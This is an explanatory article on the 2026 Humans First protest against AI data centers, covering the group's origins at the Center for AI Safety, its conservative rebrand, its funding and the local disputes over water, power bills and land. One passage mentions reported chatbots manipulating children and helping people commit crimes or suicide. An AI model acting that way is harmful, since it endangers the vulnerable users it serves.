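# The 2026 conservative day of protest against AI data centers in the United States

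## What was announced in June 2026, and the dispute behind it

On June 18, 2026, Humans First, an American conservative group that wants stricter rules on artificial intelligence (AI), announced a "Nationwide Day of Protest" against AI data centers, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI systems. It set the protest for Saturday, July 18. The group's chair, Amy Kremer, is a longtime supporter of President Donald Trump and was an early organizer of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that began in 2009. Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers*, which broke the news, reported that rallies were planned in at least 13 locations in Georgia, California, Texas, Florida and Virginia.

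Humans First told Axios that the protests would give grassroots Americans, "particularly grassroots conservatives", a voice in the debate over data center policy. In an angrier statement, Kremer accused politicians in Washington of "doing the bidding of big tech and big AI billionaires" while ignoring the conservative base. She objected to both the "unchecked and unwanted expansion" of data centers and "the dangerous AI systems being built within them". These complaints may come from different people, since someone who lives beside a building site may care about noise and water but have no opinion on AI. Most of the dangers listed on the rallies' website were local concerns: secrecy, water use, air pollution, energy, land use and noise. The list also included national security.

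The group said anyone could come, though it mainly wanted to rally conservatives. At least one progressive group, a local chapter of Indivisible, joined in. Indivisible's *National Day of Data Center Protests* advertises the chapter's event, planned for the morning of July 18, and repeats Kremer's phrase about unchecked and unwanted expansion. The plan grew quickly, reaching 37 states three days before the protest, according to Plautz (2026) in *The right rises against data centers*. Reuters reported the final tally in *Data center opponents stage 142 protests across 42 US states* (2026).

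### What an AI data center is

A data center houses servers, the computers that store data and do work for other computers, along with the equipment that connects and cools them. *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026), a policy brief from the Rockefeller Institute of Government in New York, traces data centers back to the 1940s, when a single computer filled a room. Opening a web page today still means sending a request to a data center, but AI has changed the chips inside and the amount of power they need. Generative AI, which writes text or makes pictures, runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do large amounts of calculation and get very hot. Older data centers blow cold air between the racks of servers, while newer AI data centers often pipe chilled liquid straight to the chips or submerge whole servers in coolant.

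The industry calls its largest sites "hyperscale", but the term has no settled definition. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a report from Congress's nonpartisan research staff, puts the threshold at 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet. Scott also uses 5,000 servers but puts the floor area at 100,000 square feet.

Power use separates the old kind of data center from the new more clearly. According to *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, an ordinary data center draws 10 to 25 megawatts. A hyperscale AI one draws 100 or more, which over a year is as much electricity as 100,000 households use. (Scott puts it at 81,000 average American homes.) The IEA estimated that the largest then under construction could use as much as 2 million households. A county that agrees to a site like that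 is taking on a customer that uses as much electricity as a city. By 2027, a single rack of servers about as big as a large refrigerator could have the peak demand of 65 households, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

Companies were building so many data centers because the use of AI was growing faster than its efficiency. The IEA found that the energy needed for one AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, and that a simple text question now takes less electricity than running a television for the same time. But people moved on to generating video, long reasoning and multi-step tasks, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request. The main providers also reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year earlier. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital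 projects in 2025. Four days after the Humans First announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that the largest American ones had set aside $725 billion for 2026, most of it for data centers.

It is uncertain how much of this will be built. Lawson and colleagues cite a Department of Energy study projecting that data centers will use between 9.5% and 15.3% of American electricity in 2030, up from 4.7% in 2024. They also cite an investment bank's estimate that only 50 to 60% of the capacity due in the next year or two will open on time. Local opposition is one reason, and it blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first three months of 2026.

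The first rallies listed were mostly in states with many data centers. Four of the five protest states were among the top five in Scott's count for February 2026, with 570 data centers in Virginia, 407 in Texas, 288 in California and 207 in Georgia. Florida was twelfth, with 107. The overlap may not mean much, since California, Texas and Florida are also the three most populous states and Kremer comes from Georgia.

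### Who decides whether one is built

More than one official has a say in approving a data center. States and localities have most of the power to decide where one may be built, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure*. Federal agencies are involved in particular cases, such as when a nuclear plant or a new gas pipeline would supply the site.

A developer usually starts with the county or city. Zoning law divides land into districts and sets out what an owner may build in each, so the developer first checks whether the local code already allows the project on that land. AGC's *Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations*, a guide from a builders' trade association, also starts with this question. The answer matters a great deal to neighbors. If data centers are a "by-right" use, a developer who meets the written standards needs no special permission,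 but if they are a "conditional" use, the developer has to ask for it, and local officials can attach terms or refuse. Loudoun County, Virginia, the world's largest data center market, changed data centers from a by-right to a conditional use, according to *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a survey of the law on local building pauses.

Different officials regulate electricity. State utility commissions approve the rates that homes and businesses pay and the investments that utilities recover through those rates, according to the law firm Pillsbury, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale markets and long-distance transmission. If a utility has to build new lines and a new power plant for one very large customer, the state commission decides how much of the cost that customer pays and how much is added to everyone else's bills. For this reason, some commissions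 have created a separate class of rates for very large users.

State legislatures subsidize data centers. Scott cites a count by Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, which found that 36 states had incentives specifically for data centers and only 11 of them disclosed which companies benefited. Texas reportedly spent $1 billion in fiscal year 2025. Kansas waives its sales tax on construction and equipment for a company that invests $250 million, and requires it to create only 20 jobs. Data centers also generate tax revenue, including $733 million for Loudoun County in fiscal year 2023, according to Virginia's governor at the time. Still, The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* describes growing doubt among state lawmakers about the incentives, and cites a Brookings Institution report that found data centers create some local jobs but fewer than many promoters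 claim.

Legislatures can also take the decision away from the county. West Virginia did so in 2025 with a law that stops counties and towns from enforcing local rules on data centers.

Bommarito defines a moratorium as a temporary prohibition on development while the government studies a problem and prepares new rules. A moratorium with no end date or no study under way is effectively a ban, and courts may strike it down. They most often uphold moratoriums lasting six months to a year. Local governments' power to pass one varies by state, and those in Virginia and Pennsylvania lack it. A Virginian who protested on July 18 could therefore ask the county to tighten zoning or reject a project, but had to ask the state for a moratorium.

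Nobody has a full count of these measures. Bommarito found 222 communities with moratoriums by April 2026, but his total includes pauses on solar farms, wind turbines and battery storage. The National League of Cities found at least 76 local governments that had tried to pause or ban data centers, most of them successfully, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Only three of the 76 had passed permanent bans. The league's figure is surely low, because a university tracker that Route Fifty also cites lists almost 40 in Georgia alone.

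On the day of the announcement, no state had a moratorium in force. Maine's governor had vetoed one in April because it made no exception for a project already under way in the town of Jay (Rockefeller Institute of Government, 2026). New York's legislature had just passed a moratorium bill. In *The data center backlash that's uniting America*, published on June 17, Engelfried (2026) welcomed the bill as a turning point for a movement that environmental and left-wing groups had done much to build. New York's governor imposed her own pause on July 14, four days before the protest. It lasts up to a year and covers data centers with a peak demand above 50 megawatts, according to a summary by the North Dakota Legislature.

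Humans First's *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked*, which appears to be a preview version of its protest website, calls the group "pro-innovation" and rejects a national moratorium outright. It instead asserts each community's right to fight for openness and a fair deal.

### The Tea Party and MAGA

Kremer announced the protest "in the spirit of the Tea Party", and her argument relies heavily on the comparison. The Tea Party took its name from the colonists who threw British tea into Boston harbor in 1773. It began in early 2009, after the government had rescued failing banks and as President Barack Obama was starting a large spending program. Its members rallied against bailouts, taxes and what they saw as a government grown too big. They were also angry with their own party and backed challengers to sitting Republicans. Kremer helped organize some of the first protests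 and later chaired the Tea Party Express, a group that ran national bus tours, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*.

MAGA stands for "Make America Great Again", Trump's slogan in the 2016 election, and has become the name for his movement and its supporters. It shares the Tea Party's distrust of established politicians, but adds hostility to immigration and free trade and, above all, personal loyalty to Trump. According to Kremer, the Tea Party turned into MAGA. She helped organize the rally in Washington on January 6, 2021, that preceded the attack on the Capitol, and told the crowd there that the Tea Party had "morphed into something bigger and better". She was an organizer describing her own side, and many people who marched in 2009 for lower spending and smaller government would not accept her description of their movement.

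The comparison with the Tea Party of 2009 fits the 2026 protest quite well on tax breaks but less well on the role of government. The demands on the Indivisible page include an end to "corporate welfare, sweetheart deals, and taxpayer bailouts", which the Tea Party could also have demanded. But a county that refuses a permit restricts what an owner can build on private land, and Humans First wanted the federal government to do more as well. In May it had organized a letter in which more than 60 people from Trump's circle asked him to require a government review of the most powerful AI models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. The New Republic's *IT'S A GOOD THING* describes the letter as an appeal to slow data center construction, but the passage it quotes, which opens by thanking the president, is about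 vetting AI models.

### Against the policy, for the president

Three days before the announcement, the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* (2026) described Trump as favoring a rapid buildout while states and cities looked for ways to restrain it. At the prompting of his energy secretary, FERC ordered regional grid operators on June 18, the day of the announcement, to show that their rules could handle connections for very large users or to propose new ones. In August, after the protest, Trump said at a White House event that if he were a mayor or governor with the chance of a big data center, "I would absolutely want it", and added that many of them had a very beautiful design.

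Kremer answered that "it's really not about President Trump", a remark that Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* takes from a Washington Post report. She blamed lawmakers for not doing their jobs. The approval process partly supports her, since people can fight a data center before the zoning board, the utility commission and the legislature without mentioning the White House. But the push to build faster came from Trump's own administration, and he had the power to order the review of AI models that Humans First asked for in May. TechRadar's *US Conservatives organize 'Nationwide Day of Protest'* predicted that the issue would divide his supporters, many of whom back him and his energy plans but do not want the data centers. Humans First expected Trump's own voters to join its protest against something he was promoting.

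## How Humans First was founded and became a conservative group

Humans First had been a conservative group for only about two months when it announced the July protest. It started out nonpartisan, with a left wing and a right wing, and Kremer ran only the right wing. Two employees of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit concerned with severe risks from AI, incorporated the group, and CAIS lent it money.

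### Joe Allen and the Center for AI Safety

Joe Allen says he helped start the conversation. He was a concert rigger before he turned to writing about technology and became an editor and correspondent for *War Room*, the podcast of former Trump strategist Steve Bannon. There he covered transhumanism, the belief that technology can free people from the limits of the human condition. Allen thinks this belief is far too common among Silicon Valley's leaders and should trouble Christians because it puts human invention above God's creation. He told Transformer, a publication about AI, that by May 2025 he was summing up his views as "Humans First". Transformer's August profile of Kremer gives the fullest account of the group's origins.

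Around the same time, Allen began thinking about a movement that would include both *War Room*'s audience and disaffected liberals. Most people already campaigning on AI were researchers and advocates who feared that it could lead to humanity's ruin, whom Allen calls "doomers". He thought they exaggerated, but that their warnings were compelling enough to build a social movement on. He and the doomers agreed that conservatives would come around if someone explained the issue to them.

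In 2025 Allen met CAIS's executive director, Dan Hendrycks, and its managing director, Oliver Zhang. He says they began talking that summer about creating Humans First. CAIS, which does technical and policy research and has a separate lobbying arm, did not answer Transformer's questions, so this account of the talks relies on Allen alone. The likely motive was that many people in AI safety had concluded that conservatives were ready to take up the issue and only needed the right leader. Jason Hausenloy, who leads CAIS's policy work, said in a personal capacity that Humans First was aligned with CAIS's mission, and that both cared about "everyday Americans" having a say.

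Allen was also in touch with other AI safety people. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile essay in The Dossier by the newsletter writer Jordan Schachtel, cites reporting in The Verge that Max Tegmark, of the Future of Life Institute, invited Allen to a private gathering in Manhattan and then to a conference in New Orleans in January 2026. About 90 political and civic leaders there produced a "Pro-Human AI Declaration". Its signatories included Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the AFL-CIO union federation and the Progressive Democrats of America. Schachtel treats the conference as part of one long operation to win over the right. It was at least another attempt that winter, besides Humans First, to bring left and right together over AI.

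### Incorporation, and the search for a conservative

In January 2026, Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, a special project associate at CAIS, incorporated a group in California that would become Humans First. Schachtel names the same two people and adds that they set up a companion lobbying entity two months later. Charities commonly do this because American law limits how much they may lobby. According to an NBC News report quoted by Transformer, CAIS "incubated" the group and gave it an initial loan, which Humans First would repay after raising donations from individuals.

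CAIS still needed someone to lead the conservative half. Its staff asked several people in AI safety for names, including Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organizer who now runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI. Steinhauser suggested Kremer early in 2026. She had met Allen a few weeks earlier. Humans First says that Tom Gaitens, now one of its advisers, also helped recruit her. Steinhauser wanted her because she could gather large numbers of ordinary people and handle the press, a combination he told Transformer is rare.

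Some reports describe Kremer as a founder or co-founder. Plautz, for example, calls Humans First "the group she founded". But in the detailed accounts, and in Kremer's own, she joined an organization that other people had set up. She said in May that Humans First had been spun out of CAIS by the time she joined, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). That overstates the separation, since CAIS staff had incorporated the group that same winter and had asked around for someone to do her job. She may have meant only that Humans First was already a separate legal entity.

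She said she joined mainly because of the growing number of stories she had read about chatbots manipulating children and about adults who got help from AI to commit crimes or take their own lives, rather than because of data centers. She was also horrified to learn how much money AI companies were spending on lobbying.

### Florida and New York

Humans First went public in March 2026 with two "coalitions". Kremer was director of conservative coalitions, and Alexander McCoy, a progressive organizer, directed the left coalition. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet hostile to the group, reported, citing NBC, that the head of the group's left-leaning outreach had worked to turn out voters for Kamala Harris, Trump's Democratic opponent in 2024. That description matches McCoy's role. Allen had left *War Room* after five years to help start the group, according to a TIME feature that became Humans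 First's first social media post.

The organizers began in Florida, holding town halls in four cities in the first week. They had held nine by the time Spitfire News, an independent newsletter, attended one in New York later in March. Allen advertised the tour on *War Room*, where Bannon told listeners that he had been working behind the scenes for months with "major players" in the industry. He promised that notable figures would join him on the steps of the state capitol in Tallahassee. Two of them were Kremer and Alice Rothbauer, the group's Florida director. Rothbauer was vice chairman of the Republican Party of Sarasota County and had volunteered at an anti-abortion pregnancy center.

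Humans First had gone to Florida to support an "AI Bill of Rights" proposed by Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican. Among other things, it would bar children from having accounts with companion chatbots without a parent's consent. The state senate passed it, but the speaker of the house, Daniel Perez, said his chamber would not vote on it. Kremer led a group to his office to demand that he pass the bill.

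The New York meeting was very different. More than fifty people came to an auditorium in St. Michael's Church, on Manhattan's Upper West Side, and the audience seemed to lean liberal. Some wore merchandise for the city's socialist mayor, Zohran Mamdani. All three organizers who spoke had a background on the left. One of the meeting's organizers, Jeremy Ornstein, had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a climate campaign opposed to Trump. Allen, who had voted for Trump, sat in a back corner and did not speak. McCoy told the room that the fight against the AI companies had given him "weird bedfellows", including people he agreed with on practically nothing else.

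The organizers had chosen the district because AI companies were spending millions there to defeat Alex Bores, a candidate for an open seat in Congress who wanted to regulate them. Bores had previously worked as a data scientist at the software company Palantir. The organizers presented a pledge for politicians to refuse money from "Big AI". The term covered 11 companies, including Palantir, OpenAI, Anthropic and X, and anyone who had invested more than $150 million in them. Some organizers also suggested that AI could surpass human intelligence and kill everyone, which is the kind of danger CAIS was set up to study.

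Running both campaigns under one name already posed a problem. In Manhattan the organizers mentioned the Florida bill only briefly, during questions. When they asked who was worried about mass surveillance, nearly everyone raised a hand. Yet a law that keeps children off chatbots would probably require companies to check everyone's age, perhaps by collecting government identity documents. Spitfire News' reporter noticed this conflict, but Allen, asked about it afterwards, thought the objection was nonsense. Both audiences distrusted AI companies, but the bill that Kremer had marched into the speaker's office to demand might have alienated much of the New York audience.

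### The April rebrand

Humans First stopped being nonpartisan exactly a month after the New York meeting, by the Washington Examiner's count. It announced that it was now an organization of "grassroots conservatives committed to fighting for an America First AI policy", led by Kremer. "America First" is one of Trump's slogans. In the press release, Kremer accused "Big Tech billionaires" of having thrown Trump off their platforms and silenced doubters during the COVID pandemic, and of now wanting to develop dangerous AI without restraint.

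Kremer had been making this case before the rebrand. In an April 8 opinion piece for The Washington Times (2026), which identified her as "now at Humans First", she wrote on behalf of MAGA and gave no sign that her organization also had a left wing. She described talking to Trump supporters at a large conservative conference in Dallas, where people brought up data centers, electricity bills and lost jobs. She also warned that losing control of AI systems could lead to human extinction, so her message still included CAIS's main worry alongside complaints familiar to Republican audiences. The rebrand made the right wing's messaging official for the whole group.

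In the piece, Kremer argued that insurgent movements have more to fear from people who co-opt them than from open enemies. She was referring to technology billionaires, but a critic on the right had been saying much the same about the people who set up Humans First since March.

Kremer says the split was practical. She told the Washington Examiner that a joint organization was a great idea in theory, but that the left and the right use different words and work in completely different ways. She told Transformer that people in a movement have to trust its leaders, and that her supporters disagreed with the left's about something as basic as whether Trump or Harris should be president.

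The other explanation is that Trump's allies forced the change. They had been attacking Humans First as a creation of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and whose donors have funded much of the work on AI risk. Many of the investors and entrepreneurs who want few limits on AI consider effective altruism inherently left-wing. Transformer concluded that this criticism "seems to have played a significant role" in the rebrand, even though most of it was confined to X and private conversations in Washington. Some of the critics had influence with the president, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. Trump is known to distrust political groups that are friendly with Democrats.

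The timing is consistent with the attacks having prompted the rebrand. Schachtel published a first article about the group's origins in March, and Sacks and Elon Musk praised it on X when it came out, according to The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement*. The group rebranded in April. But this evidence is circumstantial, and neither Transformer nor the Washington Examiner quotes anyone inside the group who says the attacks forced it to rebrand.

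The two explanations are hard to separate. If conservatives will not trust an organization that has a left wing, then an article telling them about it damages the organization, as Kremer's point about trust implies. The meetings in Florida and New York suggest that she was right about the strain and that it would have grown. The attacks may explain why the group changed so quickly, less than two months after the experiment became public.

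The rebrand failed to satisfy the critics. Transformer found that, if anything, it inflamed them. In August, a source familiar with the administration said nobody in the group had access to the White House or influence there, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026).

Humans First was nonpartisan in March and America First from April. The Daily Wire, writing after the June announcement, reverses this order when it says the group walked back its talk of an "America First AI policy" by describing itself as nonpartisan. The New Republic, which is far friendlier, says that effective altruists fostered the group to bring conservatives into the fight against data centers and then handed it over to them, which it sees as ordinary coalition-building. Its account of the handover is fair, but the purpose it gives is doubtful, because in March the group was campaigning about chatbots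 and political money, and Transformer describes data centers as a later pivot.

### Who left, and what became of the left wing

Allen, who had been using the group's name since 2025, did not want to belong to either a conservative or a progressive organization. The group listed him as a senior fellow after the rebrand, according to The Dossier, but he had left by August. He told Transformer he left because of the split into right and left, though he admitted that nonpartisanship might be "a pipe dream".

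The left coalition was supposed to become its own organization, but four months after the announcement the separation was still unfinished. According to a job posting and an unnamed source, each organization would have its own executive director, but neither had announced one. McCoy worked on the separation for a while and then also left. Of the three people most prominent in March, only Kremer remained.

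According to Transformer, the new arrangement probably does not work very differently from the old one, in which two partisan teams had been operating more or less separately under a shared name. That may be true of the daily work, but the groups' public identities changed more, since after April the name "Humans First" belonged to the conservatives and the progressives had to start again without it.

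### Amy Kremer's record

Kremer left her job as a Delta Air Lines flight attendant to raise her daughter. She entered politics in 2009 through a blog and the first Tea Party protests. She was a founding member of Tea Party Patriots, a national group, but left that October for the Tea Party Express, which ran the bus tours, and stayed there until 2014. Her former colleagues sued her, alleging that she had tried to keep others from using the group's shared resources.

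She was an early backer of Trump. In 2016 she helped start Great America PAC, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. She left it within months and co-founded Women for Trump. In 2017 she ran for Congress in a special election in Georgia and got 351 votes. The White House invited her to the Oval Office the night before Trump's 2019 State of the Union address. CAIS's contacts were looking for someone who could fill rallies, which she has done much more successfully than running for office.

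Kremer was also one of the first people to promote the false story that President Obama was not born in the United States, and Transformer describes her as a leading denier of the 2020 election result. When the publication put the phrase "conspiracy theories" to Chris Barron, the spokesman for Humans First, he objected to it. Without mentioning Obama, he said she had only had questions about voting irregularities and the origins of COVID.

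After Trump lost in 2020, Women for America First, which Kremer had founded with her daughter Kylie, ran a national bus tour disputing the result that led up to the rally near the White House on January 6, 2021. Kremer helped obtain the rally permit, which listed Kylie as the person in charge. Kremer took no part in the attack on the Capitol that followed, and issued a statement condemning the violence. The House committee investigating the attack later subpoenaed her.

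She is also one of Georgia's members of the Republican National Committee (RNC), the party's national governing body, to which the state's Republicans elected her in 2024. Talcott (2026), in *Sitting RNC member challenges Trump on data centers*, noted that it was odd for a committee member to lead a campaign, soon to include a bus tour, against something the party's own president supports. Kremer had disagreed with Trump before. In 2022, after he endorsed a Senate candidate in Alabama whom she did not favor, she said he was disconnected from the party's base.

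This history is a large part of why Kremer is useful to Humans First, because someone who organized the January 6 rally is hard to dismiss as a secret liberal. "I will stand against anybody with my conservative credentials", she told Transformer. But the same history puts off progressives who might otherwise join her protests, and some free-market conservatives.

### The people hired since

The group's first big project after the rebrand was the May letter asking Trump to have the government vet powerful AI models. Bannon and Steinhauser signed it along with Kremer, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

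Humans First also took on six advisers and staff, and many of them came from Trump's campaigns or from the wider MAGA movement:

- Cathy Latham, the Texas state director, signed a document falsely certifying that Trump had won Georgia in 2020. A grand jury indicted her in 2023, and Trump later pardoned her.
- Chris Barron, who handles communications, spoke for the Trump campaign in the media in 2016.
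- Ken Mayo, a contractor who works on coalitions, directed field operations for Trump's campaign in the Florida primary.
- Tom Gaitens, the adviser who helped bring Kremer in, was a Trump delegate.
- Sarah Makin, another adviser, was a senior adviser to the president and vice president in Trump's first administration.

These connections to Trump's circle are real, but most date from his 2016 campaign or first administration. That experience does not get anyone a meeting in 2026, and Barron does not claim that it does. He told Axios that the group's people had been loyal to the president "from the very beginning", and that Trump would eventually understand what his base wanted. The hires make it hard to argue that Humans First is conservative in name only, because committed Trump supporters were running it by the summer, whoever started it.

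### What is known about the money

CAIS's loan is the only funding for Humans First that anyone has documented in detail, but Kremer declined to tell Transformer how large it was. She said that the group had not repaid it as of August and planned to increase its fundraising over the following months to do so. Humans First did not respond when Transformer asked whether it had other funders. In May, Kremer had said she was raising money but did not name any donors.

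CAIS's own money came partly from effective altruists. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker rooted in that movement and now called Coefficient Giving, gave CAIS more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. The Dossier puts the total at more than $12 million. Coefficient Giving's main backer, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, also invested in Anthropic, a company on Humans First's "Big AI" list.

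Accounts of the link between Moskovitz and Humans First differ in how many intermediate steps they include. The Washington Examiner writes that "its early funding" came from Open Philanthropy, but "its" could refer to either CAIS or Humans First. The documented grants went to CAIS. Kremer says that Moskovitz had not given CAIS anything for several years, that Humans First had taken no money from him, and that she did not know who he was. She may be right that he gave Humans First nothing directly. But his grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, had supported CAIS, which lent money to Humans First. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of the grant money was part of that loan.

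The size of the loan matters because, if it also paid for the staff hired after April, CAIS, a San Francisco nonprofit, was still financing the group after it became conservative. A loan that covered only a few months of town halls would have been modest support from a parent organization. In either case, the group still owed the money after it formally separated from CAIS.

Transformer, which got most of these answers from Kremer, has its own stake in the matter because its primary funder is Coefficient Giving, as it discloses in the article. That is a reason to check its account against others. On the incorporation, it agrees with Schachtel, who is very hostile to Humans First.

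Tax records may eventually settle some of this. By March, Humans First had applied for recognition as a 501(c)(3) charity, and such charities normally have to file a public tax return each year. Because the group was incorporated in January 2026, its first return may not be due until 2027. The return should show what the group owes, but the public copy usually omits donors' names.

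## What Humans First objects to and what it demands

The protest website listed seven complaints about AI data centers: secrecy, water, air pollution, national security, energy, land use and noise. Secrecy and the risk of higher electricity bills can come up almost anywhere a company wants to build. The strength of the complaints about water, air, land and noise depends mostly on the site, and national security is a weak argument against any particular building.

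### Secrecy

Humans First accuses AI companies of using "backroom deals, NDAs, and shell companies" to impose data centers on towns. An NDA, or nondisclosure agreement, can stop local officials from naming the company they are negotiating with. A shell company, which has no real business of its own, buys the land so that public records do not show the true buyer. Neighbors may then not hear about the project until the council is about to vote, or later.

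In Hermantown, Minnesota, a citizens' group sued the city over a proposed $1.5 billion Google data center code-named "Project Loon". The group alleges that the city broke state law by secretly rezoning 200 acres and meeting Google's representatives behind closed doors, according to longform.social. Those are only allegations, but people elsewhere describe similar experiences. In the National Wildlife Federation's *The AI Data Center Boom Is an Environmental Justice Crisis* (2026), a report on a series of roundtables, community advocates recall learning about projects from permit notices, from rumors, or after the company had started operating.

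The industry has replied publicly in general terms. Josh Levi, president of its lobbying group, the Data Center Coalition, told Reuters that it was working with policymakers and residents so that data centers "strengthen, not strain" the places they operate. Developers have an ordinary commercial reason for secrecy, since landowners ask for more money once they know that Google is the buyer. But that reason no longer applies once the company has secured the land, and it is a poor excuse for hiding the buyer's name at a rezoning hearing.

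This is probably the group's best complaint, because people can agree with it whatever they think of data centers. Even a resident who wants the tax revenue needs to know how much water and power the site will use.

### Electricity bills

Critics on the right say that ordinary customers will pay for much of the equipment that supplies data centers. According to a commentary in the conservative outlet The Blaze, when a data center needs new substations, transmission lines or transformers, utilities "spread those costs across every household and small business" in the area.

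Whether this happens depends on how the state sets rates. A regulated utility adds up its costs for the year, including a return for its investors, and the state commission divides the total among groups of customers. Commissions commonly divide fixed costs, such as power plants and lines, according to how much power each group draws when demand peaks.

A hypothetical utility's customers draw 5,000 megawatts at the peak. Its fixed costs are $600 million a year, or $120 per kilowatt of peak demand. One million households make up half of that peak, so they pay half of the costs, or $300 each a year. Then a data center asks for 500 megawatts. The utility spends $1.5 billion on a power plant and lines to serve it, which adds about $180 million a year in repayment, investor returns and taxes.

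Fixed costs are now $780 million and the peak is 5,500 megawatts, so the cost per kilowatt rises to about $142. The data center pays $71 million of the $180 million that it caused. Everyone else pays the other $109 million, and each household's share goes up by about $55 a year. Other assumptions give quite different results:

| Case | Fixed costs per year | Peak demand | Each household pays |
|---|---|---|---|
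| Before the data center | $600 million | 5,000 MW | $300 |
| New plant, everyone shares the cost | $780 million | 5,500 MW | $355 |
| New plant, but the data center never opens | $780 million | 5,000 MW | $390 |
| Utility has spare capacity and adds only $20 million | $620 million | 5,500 MW | $282 |
| New plant, the data center pays all of the added cost | $780 million | 5,500 MW | $300 |

Bills go up if serving the new customer costs more per kilowatt than the old average, and go down if it costs less, which is why supporters can say that data centers make power cheaper while opponents say the reverse. The worst case for households is that a utility builds for a customer who never arrives, which is a real risk when so many planned projects are uncertain. Some states have created a separate class of rates for very large users, which can move households from the situation in the second row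 of the table to the one in the last.

Some of the figures in circulation are misleading. The German broadcaster DW reports that electricity prices rose 267% over five years in states with many data centers. That would turn a $100 household bill into $367, which has not happened in any state. The figure seems to describe wholesale prices in the worst-affected places.

Even people who want more data centers take this complaint seriously. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank that considers data centers vital to American technological leadership, urges "great care" over who bears the cost of their energy infrastructure. The White House wanted technology companies to publicly pledge not to raise electricity prices or strain water supplies, according to The New Republic's *Data Centers Are the Enemy We’ve All Been Waiting For*, which cites Politico. A public pledge is weaker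 than a rate rule, which a state commission can enforce.

### Water and air

Many data centers cool their servers by evaporating water, which removes it from the local supply. A data center can use up to five million gallons a day, according to DW, about as much as a city of 50,000 people. Many projects need far less. The project that protesters opposed in California's Imperial County could use 260 million gallons a year, or roughly 700,000 a day, but it would be in a desert and draw its water from the Colorado River.

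Defenders of the industry usually answer complaints about water use with national totals. The Goldwater Institute's *The Data Center Debate* (2026), a free-market guide, says that data centers account for less than 0.05% of US freshwater withdrawals, a tiny fraction of what farms and power plants take. Walsh (2026), an Energy Department official, writes in *The Truth About AI Data Centers* that one of the most common misconceptions about data centers is that they use enormous amounts of water.

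A town can run short of water even if the national figure is right, because water is hard to move from a wet state to a dry one. Francesca Dominici, a biostatistician at Harvard, told DW that companies choose sites for cheap land and quick approval and do not consider water at all. That is surely too sweeping, but she is right to focus on where companies build. The cooling system matters too. Designs that recirculate liquid through closed pipes lose much less water, although they may need more electricity to remove the heat.

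A data center's air pollution depends on its source of power. Data centers keep diesel generators for power cuts, and some companies install gas turbines on site because the grid cannot supply them soon enough. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI ran 35 turbines without pollution controls or adequate permits, according to the AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers*, a guide for opponents. *Data Centers, the Climate Crisis, and Community Defense*, from the activist outlet Unicorn Riot, gives the same count and reports 230,000 Nvidia chips at the site. A study cited by The New Republic estimated that a single data center in Northern Virginia causes $53 million to $99 million in health damage a year. Neither figure is precise, because such estimates rely on models of how pollution spreads and on the dollar value researchers assign to an early death.

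Levi, speaking for the industry, again answers in general terms, saying that companies are mitigating negative effects on nearby homes and businesses. Regulators may miss the full problem because, as the National Wildlife Federation points out, a permit may cover one source or one pollutant, while residents breathe all the pollutants together.

Moving data centers off the public grid, a popular remedy for high electricity bills, can worsen air pollution. The Washington Examiner's *Protecting consumer grid and corporate responsibility aren’t at odds* (2026), an opinion piece published the day before Humans First announced its protest, urged technology companies to stop relying on overburdened public grids. Trump has said that data centers must pay for their own power. A company that builds its own gas plant may spare its neighbors the cost of new power lines, but it could burn the gas next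 to their homes.

### Land and noise

Prince William County, Virginia, illustrates the complaint about land. Developers there proposed the "Digital Gateway" on about 2,000 acres near the Civil War battlefield at Manassas. According to Fortune (2025), the fight over data centers in the county led to recalls, resignations and primary defeats of elected officials. A local opponent told the magazine that the dispute was between residents and "people who want to industrialize where we live", and had never been between Republicans and Democrats.

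Conservatives have made two arguments about land that go beyond the view from a battlefield. An essay in The American Mind, a conservative journal, compares data centers to the fracking boom. It argues that rural towns gave up quiet and farmland for temporary prosperity, and that companies then left them with damaged roads and strained water supplies. Data centers, it says, would likewise use up local resources and send the value elsewhere. A commentary in The Blaze objects to the scale of Big Tech's plans for nearly every region, arguing that even good things need the right proportion.

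The fracking comparison is only partly fair, because a gas well runs dry but a data center can generate property tax revenue for as long as it operates. Nobody knows, though, how long current designs will stay useful. The Goldwater Institute argues that large campuses let developers expand in phases and keep a predictable footprint. Another common reply is to build far from people. The pro-Trump blogger Sundance (2026) observes in *President Trump Highlights Importance of Data Centers* that isolated rural sites cause little controversy compared with those near towns.

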